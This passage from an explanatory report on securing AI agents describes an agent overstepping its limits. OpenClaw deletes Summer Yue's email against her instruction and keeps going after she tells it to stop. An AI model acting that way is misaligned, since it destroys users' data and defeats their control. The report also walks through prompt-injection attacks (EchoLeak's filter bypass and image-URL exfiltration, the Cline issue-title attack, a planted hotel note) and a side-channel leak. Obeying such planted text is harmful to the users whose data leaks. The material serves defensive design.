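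macOS similarly asks the user before one program can send automation commands to another, such as telling a mail program to send a message. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these commands by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them also lets a sandboxed command start other applications outside the sandbox without asking the user.

### What a company can enforce on its devices

An employee can turn off a limit that she set herself, perhaps because she is tired of its prompts. If a company manages her laptop, it can take some of these choices away from her.

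A company can turn on Claude Code's sandbox for everyone, forbid retrying commands outside it, and stop the agent from starting if the sandbox isn't available. These settings override the user's own and prevent a project's files from loosening the sandbox, which matters if an attacker wrote the project. On an ordinary Windows laptop, requiring the sandbox prevents Claude Code from starting.

A company can't fully control Claude Code's settings centrally, because Claude Code combines some of the company's lists with the employee's own. The company can lock the list of network hosts so that an employee can't extend it, but it can't lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. An employee can therefore still exempt a script in their personal settings.

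In Cowork, administrators can restrict which folders employees connect, and they can disable local MCP servers. If those servers are disabled, an agent in a cloud session that reaches the laptop through the desktop app can use only the file functions limited to connected folders. The company can require an enrolled device and a recent sign-in to start a cloud session. On Windows, only an administrator can turn on the separate agent accounts, and this turns them on for everyone who uses that computer.

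Strong isolation can make the company's own monitoring harder. Many companies run security software on laptops to detect suspicious programs, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they run outside the laptop.

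Companies also need to control which agents get onto their devices. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with an instruction planted in the title of a problem report. The attacker got a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A rule that allows only approved programs might have blocked the installation. Such a rule doesn't cover employees' private computers, but a company can block devices it doesn't manage from connecting to its data store.

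### The Yue mailbox

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who was running it on her own Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

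The agent started deleting anyway. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message to the agent in which she wrote that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Accounts differ on how much of Yue's email the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that she had lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that hundreds of emails were deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

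Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She thought her real inbox had been too large for the model's context, so the agent had to compress earlier text and lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible, but it is her own, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Before the incident, she had searched the agent's files for instructions to be proactive and deleted those she found, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

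The limits available on a Mac would have done little to protect the emails, because the emails were in an online mailbox that the agent reached with her permission. A folder limit would have protected the other files on the Mac mini. A list of allowed network destinations would have had to include the mail service, since the agent needed to read the messages to suggest deletions, and the proxy would then probably have let the deletions through too. Running the agent in a separate account on the computer would have made no difference if it had used the same mail credential.

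A credential that allowed reading but not deletion would have prevented the loss. An orchestrator that blocked the delete function until Yue approved a list of emails would also have prevented it. Either limit would still have applied when the model lost her instruction, because neither depended on text in the model's context.

Yue also had no way to stop the agent remotely. She could send it messages from her phone, but those were just more text for the model to process. Ending the processes worked whatever the model did. A separate credential for each session could have given her a remote way to stop the agent. Anthropic issues one to Cowork's virtual machine and can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. If Yue's mail service had offered something similar, she could have used her phone to revoke the agent's access to her email, though any emails it had already deleted would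 still have been missing from her inbox.

It is also difficult to work out afterwards who acted. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford has called for audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end and establish who was responsible. If OpenClaw used Yue's ordinary mail credential, the mail service's log may show only that she deleted her own messages. An audit would then need the agent's records from the Mac mini as well.

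Yue could at least stop everything by going to one computer. A cloud agent that reaches a mailbox through a connector doesn't need the user's computer, so it could keep deleting messages after she switched it off. To stop the agent, she would have to end the session on the vendor's servers or withdraw the connector's access to her mail.

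## Controlling where permitted data can go

Suppose Dana's agent is allowed to read a salary review and to send messages outside the company. Each call passes its own check, but together they can leak the review to a supplier. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to check where the text in each outgoing message came from and who may read it.

### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, named three conditions in 2025 that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

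- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads untrusted content, which an attacker may have written.
- It has a way to send data out.

This kind of theft works only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach something worth stealing, and the result gets back to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft, but some are much harder to do without than others. Dana's agent couldn't answer her question without private data, because the budgets are private. Untrusted content is difficult to remove because a supplier wrote one of the travel documents, and anyone who files an expense can type a note on it. The company could show the agent only the fields that finance staff have checked, which would be enough to add up the spending but not to explain it.

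Dana's question doesn't need `send_message`, so removing the function wouldn't affect her, but it would affect colleagues who use the agent to write to customers. Removing it also wouldn't stop all data from leaving the company, because a web search sends its query outside and a link in an answer can carry data in its address.

Removing one condition protects a company only against attackers who use planted text to steal data. An agent that reads nothing untrusted can still send the salary review to the wrong person by mistake, and an agent that can't send data out can still delete files. The rule is also coarse, because it treats a message to Dana's manager the same as a message to a stranger.

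### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a user's mail and documents. An outsider sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and disclose the documents' contents to the sender. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which Cross (2026) also stresses in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

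The access controls worked, because Copilot read only data its user was entitled to read. The first failure was that the stranger's email entered the same context as the company's documents, so it could influence what the model did with them. Microsoft had a filter to detect planted instructions, but the researchers worded the email to get past it. The second failure was that Copilot's answer could include an image whose address contained the stolen data, and the user's browser sent that address out when it loaded the image. The browser had a list of approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the list could forward the request to an unapproved address.

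Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that it had affected no customers. The case shows why a list of an agent's functions doesn't cover every way data can leave. Copilot could leak data by displaying an answer, so it didn't need permission to send email.

### How often injection still succeeds

The filter that EchoLeak bypassed was one detector on one product, and models have since become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

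| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 percent on a single attempt. At that rate, a criminal who emailed a planted instruction to 10,000 agents could expect about 20 successes. Anthropic was reporting on its own models. It is also one of several developers that worked with Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute on the competition behind the test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

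An earlier round of public testing found a wider range of success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user. The participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so the rates may be too high for an ordinary attack. However, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on 44 to 81 percent of the others they were tried on, so an attacker could develop one against a public model and reuse it elsewhere.

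A model's resistance to attack can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced that 78.6 percent only to 57.1 percent. Safeguards have since improved. A later VentureBeat report says they cut the rate from 31.5 to 0.5 percent for the browser agent with Opus 4.8. With Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

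Cross reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13 percent against injection through outside content. Scores this high make theft less likely, but they cover only attacks that somebody has already tried. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from the same month that tested a mix of older and newer models, still found that about 15 to 20 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on how it scored them.

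In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications, although few incidents were known. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will get past the model's instructions. A company that follows this advice needs a control that still works after an injection succeeds.

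### Labels for origin and readers

Information-flow control limits where permitted data can go. The orchestrator labels data, works out the labels of anything made from that data, and checks the labels before a function runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label to record whether data came from a trusted origin and another to list everyone who may read it.

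When a program combines two values, the result is labeled untrusted if either value is untrusted, and only people who may read both values may read it. For example, a saved summary of several budget sheets is readable only by people who may read all of those sheets. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of people who may read the two values, the readers of the result are R₁ ∩ R₂.

Before a function runs, the orchestrator applies two rules:

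- Origin: a function with serious effects may run only if the decision to call it, and the arguments that matter, have a trusted origin.
- Readers: a function may send a value only to people who may read it. If S is the set of recipients and R the value's permitted readers, S ⊆ R must hold.

The reader rule limits where the data can go, but it doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent. The origin rule alone prevents an attacker from starting a transfer, although Dana could still ask for one that breaks company policy.

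#### Dana's program with a planted note

Suppose Dana asks for the overspending teams with a short explanation for each, and wants the result sent to her manager. The explanations have to come from the notes that travellers attach to their expenses. One note, on a hotel bill, tells AI assistants to mail the finished result to an outside address. The labels might look like this:

| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
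|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Limits in the budget sheets | Trusted | Dana, her manager, the finance director |
| Approved expense amounts | Trusted | Dana, her manager, the payroll clerk |
| Expense notes | Untrusted | Dana, her manager, the payroll clerk |
| List of overspending teams | Trusted | Dana, her manager |
| Explanations | Untrusted | Dana, her manager |

The orchestrator computes the last two rows. The list combines the limits with the amounts, so the finance director and the payroll clerk drop out. The explanations also draw on the notes, which makes them untrusted. The orchestrator can now judge three possible messages:

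```text
send_message(to=manager, text=list)           passes
send_message(to=manager, text=explanations)   passes if the text may be untrusted
send_message(to=outside address, text=list)   fails
```

The third call breaks both rules, because the address came from an untrusted note and its owner isn't a permitted reader. It fails even if the model was completely deceived. The same rules would have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had treated loading an image as sending data.

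The labels have to be correct, though. The amounts are labelled trusted because finance staff approved them. Without that approval, a traveller could change Dana's list by entering a false number.

In practice, the origin rule blocks most of what an ordinary agent could usefully do once the agent has read anything from a stranger. If the model reads the notes in its own context, the orchestrator can't determine which part of that context led to the next function call. The orchestrator then has to treat the call as untrusted, even if it is a legitimate one to send the list to Dana's manager.

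### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. For Dana's request, the steps would be these:

1. The planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the functions, but no documents. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
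2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its function calls. It attaches to each value a record of its sources and its permitted readers.
3. When the program needs something from free text, it passes the text to a second model, which can't call functions. Here, that model reads the expense notes and returns an explanation for each team in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores the explanations in a variable, with labels that reflect the notes. The planning model doesn't read them.
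5. Before each function call, the interpreter runs a policy for that function. The policy is a short piece of Python that examines the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The planted sentence in the hotel note reaches only the second model. It may mislead that model into writing a strange explanation, but the model has no function for sending anything. The program already contains one message, to Dana's manager, and the note can't add another.

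Separating the models doesn't protect the arguments of a call already in the program. If Dana had asked the agent to send the result to "whoever approved the hotel bill", the second model would have to take an address from the note, and the attacker could supply their own address. The policy in the last step should catch this, because the recipient would be labeled untrusted.

#### Queries and data analysis

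The same separation suits agents that write SQL, because a query depends more on the question and the structure of the tables than on their contents. A model can write the query from Dana's question and the table descriptions, and ordinary code can show her the resulting rows in a table without the model reading them. The table descriptions must be trustworthy because the model reads them.

If the model must interpret the results, the orchestrator can give it only numbers and categories from a fixed list, and keep text columns in variables. For questions about free text, an isolated model can process one note at a time and return a category such as "hotel", "flight" or "other". A planted note can then affect only its own category.

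Confidentiality labels are harder to apply to queries. A team's expense total combines every expense line, so under the rule for combining labels, only people who may read all the lines may read the total. If the company wants more people to see the total, someone has to explicitly allow it and consider what several totals would reveal together.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that choose one function call at a time. Its orchestrator passes a result to the model if the result's label is no stricter than the label of the model's current context. It replaces anything else with a variable name. Dana's model would receive the team names and amounts, but only a variable name for each note.

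The model can pass the placeholder to another function without reading the text, or have an isolated model summarise it. It can also read the text itself, but this makes the whole context untrusted, and the orchestrator then restricts later calls. The model therefore has more freedom than CaMeL's planning model, which writes its program before seeing any results.

FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. If the isolated model may return only "yes" or "no", an attacker can influence one bit. A company may decide that such an answer is harmless enough to guide the next step, even when it comes from an untrusted document. A free-text answer could contain a new instruction, so the policy would not make the same exception.

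### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without label checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks, and FIDES with its checks switched off fell for 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The checks also prevented the agents from completing many honest tasks:

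| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The figures are task completion rates without any attack. FIDES recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where the policies allowed many functions to run after the agent had read untrusted text. The ordinary agent could use those functions freely, while GPT-4o often struggled with the variables FIDES uses. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

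The perfect security result should be treated with caution because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where the test could plant text. A company has to guess those places, and attackers can use any it misses. The result still shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of AgentDojo tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on 16 of the benchmark's banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7 percent of the runs with its policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. It did no better with another model, MiMo-v2.5, which suggests that the policies and not the model's ability caused the drop.

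The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with GPT-5.2, an attack succeeded in only one of 240 runs without them. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attack needed a function that the legitimate program would never call, so writing the program in advance was enough to defeat it. This result doesn't show that the policies are unnecessary, because the test used prepared attacks. An attacker who knew that a company ran CaMeL without policies would target function arguments the program already uses.

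Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, in a small programming language called the LLMbda calculus. With its checks always on, it completed 75 percent of the runs, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so its lead over CaMeL without policies could be due to chance. Randori kept more of its usefulness because the planning model is allowed to write exceptions into the program that treat particular untrusted values as trusted, which is called endorsement. The model writes these exceptions before any outside text can influence it, and a reviewer can find them in the code. Without them, completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

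### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks have no fixed program that works in every case. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of function calls solves it whatever the documents contain. Dana's question is data-independent because the program reads the same 12 sheets and compares the same totals each time. It would no longer be data-independent if a budget sheet could contain a note that a memo had changed its limit, because the agent would have to read the sheet to learn that it needed the memo.

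By the researchers' count, 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, 43 percent of its Slack tasks and 44 percent of its banking tasks depend on data in this way. A pure form of CaMeL's approach handles such tasks badly. The extreme case is "Do whatever this email asks," where the user lets whoever wrote the email plan the agent's actions.

Restricting a model's answers helps in milder cases. An isolated model could say only yes or no when asked whether each budget sheet mentions a later change, and the program could contain a step for each answer. A planted "yes" would make the agent ask Dana about a memo that doesn't exist, which wastes her time but sends nothing out. If the model instead chose from eight actions, an attacker could influence up to three bits (log₂ 8). But the number of bits is a poor measure of harm, because a single yes or no may decide whether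 the agent makes a payment. The company also has to judge how much harm the worst action on the list could do.

### False content sent to the right person

Labels, like capabilities and Progent's policies, can't stop an agent from sending false content to the right person. The hotel note could cause the isolated model to write that the marketing team had permission to overspend, and the message would pass every check.

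Both successful attacks in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs exploited this weakness. In each, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file's contents to complete the task. Without endorsement, the checks blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked an honest bill.

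Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's original evaluation left out the same kind of payment case, and they regard such attacks as the limit of what information-flow control can do. That seems right, because a real bill and a forged one can have the same origin and readers. A company can require that account numbers and amounts come from a trusted source, such as its list of suppliers. The orchestrator could keep the untrusted label on Dana's explanations visible in the message, so that her manager knows they come from notes nobody has checked.

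### Side channels and noninterference

A program can also reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose it contacts an outside currency service once for each overspending team. The service never receives Dana's list, but the number of calls in its log reveals how many teams are on the list. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value, and through the time a program takes to run. They propose combining repeated calls into one, capping loops whose length depends on a secret, and treating errors as ordinary results.

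The strictest standard is noninterference, which requires that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can see. If the inputs to two runs of a program differ only in data the outsider may not read, the output the outsider may read must be the same in both.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference. It covers secrets that flow directly into a message but not secrets that determine whether the agent sends one. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would practically forbid the agent from calling any function with public effects after it had read something secret. Explicit secrecy is a reasonable choice for preventing someone from copying whole documents, but it permits the leak to the currency service.

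CaMeL does track such decisions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. This version uses Dana's data:

```python
tell = True
quiet = True
if spent > limit:      # secret
    quiet = False
if quiet:
    tell = False
if tell:
    send_message(supplier, "Hello")
```

If the team overspent, `quiet` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that changes `tell`, so `tell` stays true and CaMeL never labels it secret. The supplier gets a greeting and learns that the team overspent. If the team stayed within its limit, `tell` becomes false and the supplier gets nothing. If a monitor labels variables only when the program changes them, it misses information revealed by leaving them unchanged.

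An expense note couldn't cause this leak by itself, because the planning model writes the program before anyone reads the note. The danger is greater if Dana pastes a stranger's text into her request. CaMeL also lets the planning model retry after an error, and its interpreter doesn't track what one attempt reveals to the next. Garby and colleagues warn that repeated retries could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

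Their LLMbda calculus closes both gaps. It blocks a program that tries to change public information after a secret decision, and Randori corrects its program in a practice run on invented data before it touches the real data. The researchers proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes, and a computer checked the proof. Since a model's answers vary, the theorem compares probabilities. It allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, but limits what this reveals:

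Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Δ is the statistical distance between what the outsider sees in the two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the first and second runs fail to finish. If one run always finishes and the checks stop the other run 10 percent of the time, Δ is at most 0.05. The theorem covers a program's results but not its timing, and it assumes the company has labelled its data correctly and put checks on its functions. Endorsement weakens protection against untrusted data but not protection of secrets.

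### Who writes the policies

Someone has to supply these labels and rules. In CaMeL, each function has its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of functions to end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies. They recommend a common policy language with shared rules, such as a ban on sending documents outside the company. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo. In Dana's company, the orchestrator could copy the permitted readers from the store's access control lists, so the staff would mainly have to decide which origins to trust.

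A company can find some mistakes before a program runs. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, adds this step to CaMeL. It maps every path the program could take and uses a model checker to search the map for paths that break a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can correct the program before it calls any function. The rules can cover the order of calls, such as requiring the program to compare all twelve totals before it sends any message.

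CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 origin policies from CaMeL's AgentDojo tests. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. Of 97 benign tasks run with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeLoT and CaMeL both allowed and completed 42 and both blocked 17. Another 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user had asked. In the remaining 16, the task succeeded under only one system, so CaMeLoT's check before the program runs supplements CaMeL's run-time check but can't replace it.

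Policies also slow tasks down, because a second model has to read any data the planning model isn't allowed to see. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task with ten emails could take more than ten seconds longer, based on the speed of GPT-4. Later models may be faster, and ordinary code can read structured fields such as amounts without a model.

Strict policies also block legitimate work, which is the larger problem. Tallam and Miller would vary the checks by risk. An agent could read open data after a basic check of the data's origin. It would need a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files if the change relied on untrusted data. To send email or money, it would need to pass the full checks and get a stronger form of approval. In Dana's case, the agent could send the list to her manager without interrupting her, but it would hold the explanations drawn from unchecked notes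 until she had read them.

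## Approval before an action and reversal after it

If the orchestrator holds the explanations until Dana approves them, she is the last check before they reach her manager. She may know that the marketing team never had permission to overspend, which the orchestrator can't learn from a label. But she may also approve the explanations without reading them.

### What an approval has to cover

An approval is permission that a person gives for a particular action before it runs. The person needs the authority to give it. For example, Dana can approve a message to her manager, but she can't approve access to a document she isn't allowed to open.

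The user needs to see what an action will do before approving it. If the approval prompt contains only the model's description, such as "send summary to manager", that description may not match the actual function call. The orchestrator should build the prompt from the call itself and show the function, the recipient's full address and the text to be sent.

After a user approves an action, the orchestrator has to run exactly what it showed them. If a user approves only the command `python report.py`, the agent could rewrite that file before the command runs. The orchestrator can prevent this by showing the user the code and arguments, computing a hash of both (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and refusing to run anything with a different hash. Each approval should also work only once, or a retry could send the same message twice.

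### Approving a program

Answering Dana's question takes 25 function calls. At five seconds each, approving them would take her about two minutes. Approving every call made by the program that read 1,000 of her documents would take 83 minutes, so no company would ask her to approve each one.

She could approve the program before it starts, but then she has to predict what it will do. Its loop begins `for i in ids`, and the number of identifiers depends on what the searches return, so she can't tell from the code how many there will be.

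Checking the result may not help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw work that AI agents had done. They tested the work and looked at its results, but not in ways that would reveal silent defects, which are errors that cause no visible failure. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A missing filter in Dana's program would be a silent defect, since the list of teams comes out right.

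Dana can more easily approve a limit, such as "read up to 40 documents about third-quarter travel and send nothing". She can judge that limit without reading code, and the orchestrator can enforce it and ask her again before the agent reads a 41st document. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they already work partly this way. The developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, in addition to watching agents and reviewing their work afterwards.

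Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did much less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed at that moment. A plan therefore seems to help mainly by preventing bad actions, so Dana would still need the orchestrator to stop a program that departs from it.

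### How often people refuse

Two posts by Anthropic give figures for Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share of permission prompts that users accept at 93 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do say no when the question seems worth their time. (They may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.)

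An experiment in the later post tests attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Two questions like Dana's would produce 50 prompts if the orchestrator asked about every call. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but that does not easily explain the decline within a session.

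In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. Many of those rules allow any Python program, including any that the model writes later.

More prompts can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each prompt uses up. It concludes that a system has to limit how often it asks, partly because an attacker could otherwise wear the reviewer down with requests. This result comes from a model rather than a test on people, though it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. The need to limit prompts also complicates the advice to give agents narrow permissions. Parkinson and colleagues point out that if an agent has to request each extension, the burden shifts to users, who are likely to grant broad permissions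 to get on with their work.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

Claude may read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and programmers can reverse edits through version control. Other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the reviewing model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so neither the agent's arguments for approval nor text planted in a document can reach it. For a generated script, the reviewing model has to evaluate what the script does, not just the command that starts it.

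The review has two passes. A quick one answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower one reasons about the case and may clear it. Anthropic measured the errors of an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

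The slower pass removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

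Automated review blocked 89 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that automated review had allowed. Neither caught the remaining 110. This is strong evidence that automated review is better than a tired person at spotting plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic does not claim that it is better than a careful person, and still recommends manual review for important changes to live systems.

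In an outside test of planted instructions, no attack succeeded against Claude models in this mode. But the average success rate without any review was already only 0.09 percent, so the result is weaker evidence that the reviewer works than it seems.

The main weakness for Dana is the exemption for reading, because a local agent could open all 300 synchronised documents on her laptop without triggering the review. The reviewing model also doesn't receive results, so it can't predict how many documents a search will return. Dana has the same problem with the loop over `ids`.

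### Rules that users write in advance

A user could instead answer recurring permission questions once, by writing a policy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

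One group of participants approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
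|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked overreaching actions the least. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained reliable, but the difference from the second did not. The rules let only 15 overreaching actions run automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the system asked. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions and no necessary one, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

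The middle column is the most discouraging for automated review because people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions after the model had identified all of them.

One could fairly argue that some of the seven actions stop being overreach once the user approves them. Someone who agrees to buy travel insurance for 12 dollars has authorised the purchase, even if the original task didn't include it. But people evidently answer a prompt in the middle of a task differently from a question asked in advance. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about examples of such actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule later faced an action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of these they approved it.

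The study doesn't show why people with their own rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the approval rates cover somewhat different decisions. The day was also a simulation with no real money or data. The practical lesson for Dana's company is to offer narrower rules, such as "allow messages to my manager, ask about anyone new", so that "ask" is not the only reasonable choice.

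### Whether agents ask when they should

Without a fixed rule for approval, the agent decides when to ask. Agents that consult the user tend to overstep less, but *DelegationBench* suggests that they consult less often than their stated judgments imply. It contains 156 short scenarios, most of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

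Ten models first judged proposed actions in a set of scenarios, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. They then carried out 48 of the scenarios themselves with simulated functions. Every model asked less often when carrying out the scenarios than when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of its runs. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause is unclear. A company still shouldn't rely on a model's judgments of proposed actions to predict when it will stop and ask.

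Models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act when the action was irreversible, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. If that holds outside the tested scenarios, an agent may be less likely to delete something permanently but about as likely to message a large group. The evidence is thin, because each feature was tested in only three families of scenarios, and some of the scenario pairs meant to vary reversibility also changed something else.

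The user's answer can also be ambiguous. When a model asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" led it to act in 117 of 120 cases (97.5 percent). When the question offered an alternative, "yes" led it to act in 65 percent of cases. If an agent asks Dana whether to send the explanations now or wait until she has checked the notes, "yes" doesn't show which option she wants, but the agent may still send them.

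With explicit written rules, three of the models decided correctly at least 97 percent of the time. A rule such as "ask before deleting anything permanently" is therefore worth writing into the instructions, and the orchestrator can enforce it when a model decides incorrectly.

### Actions that someone can undo

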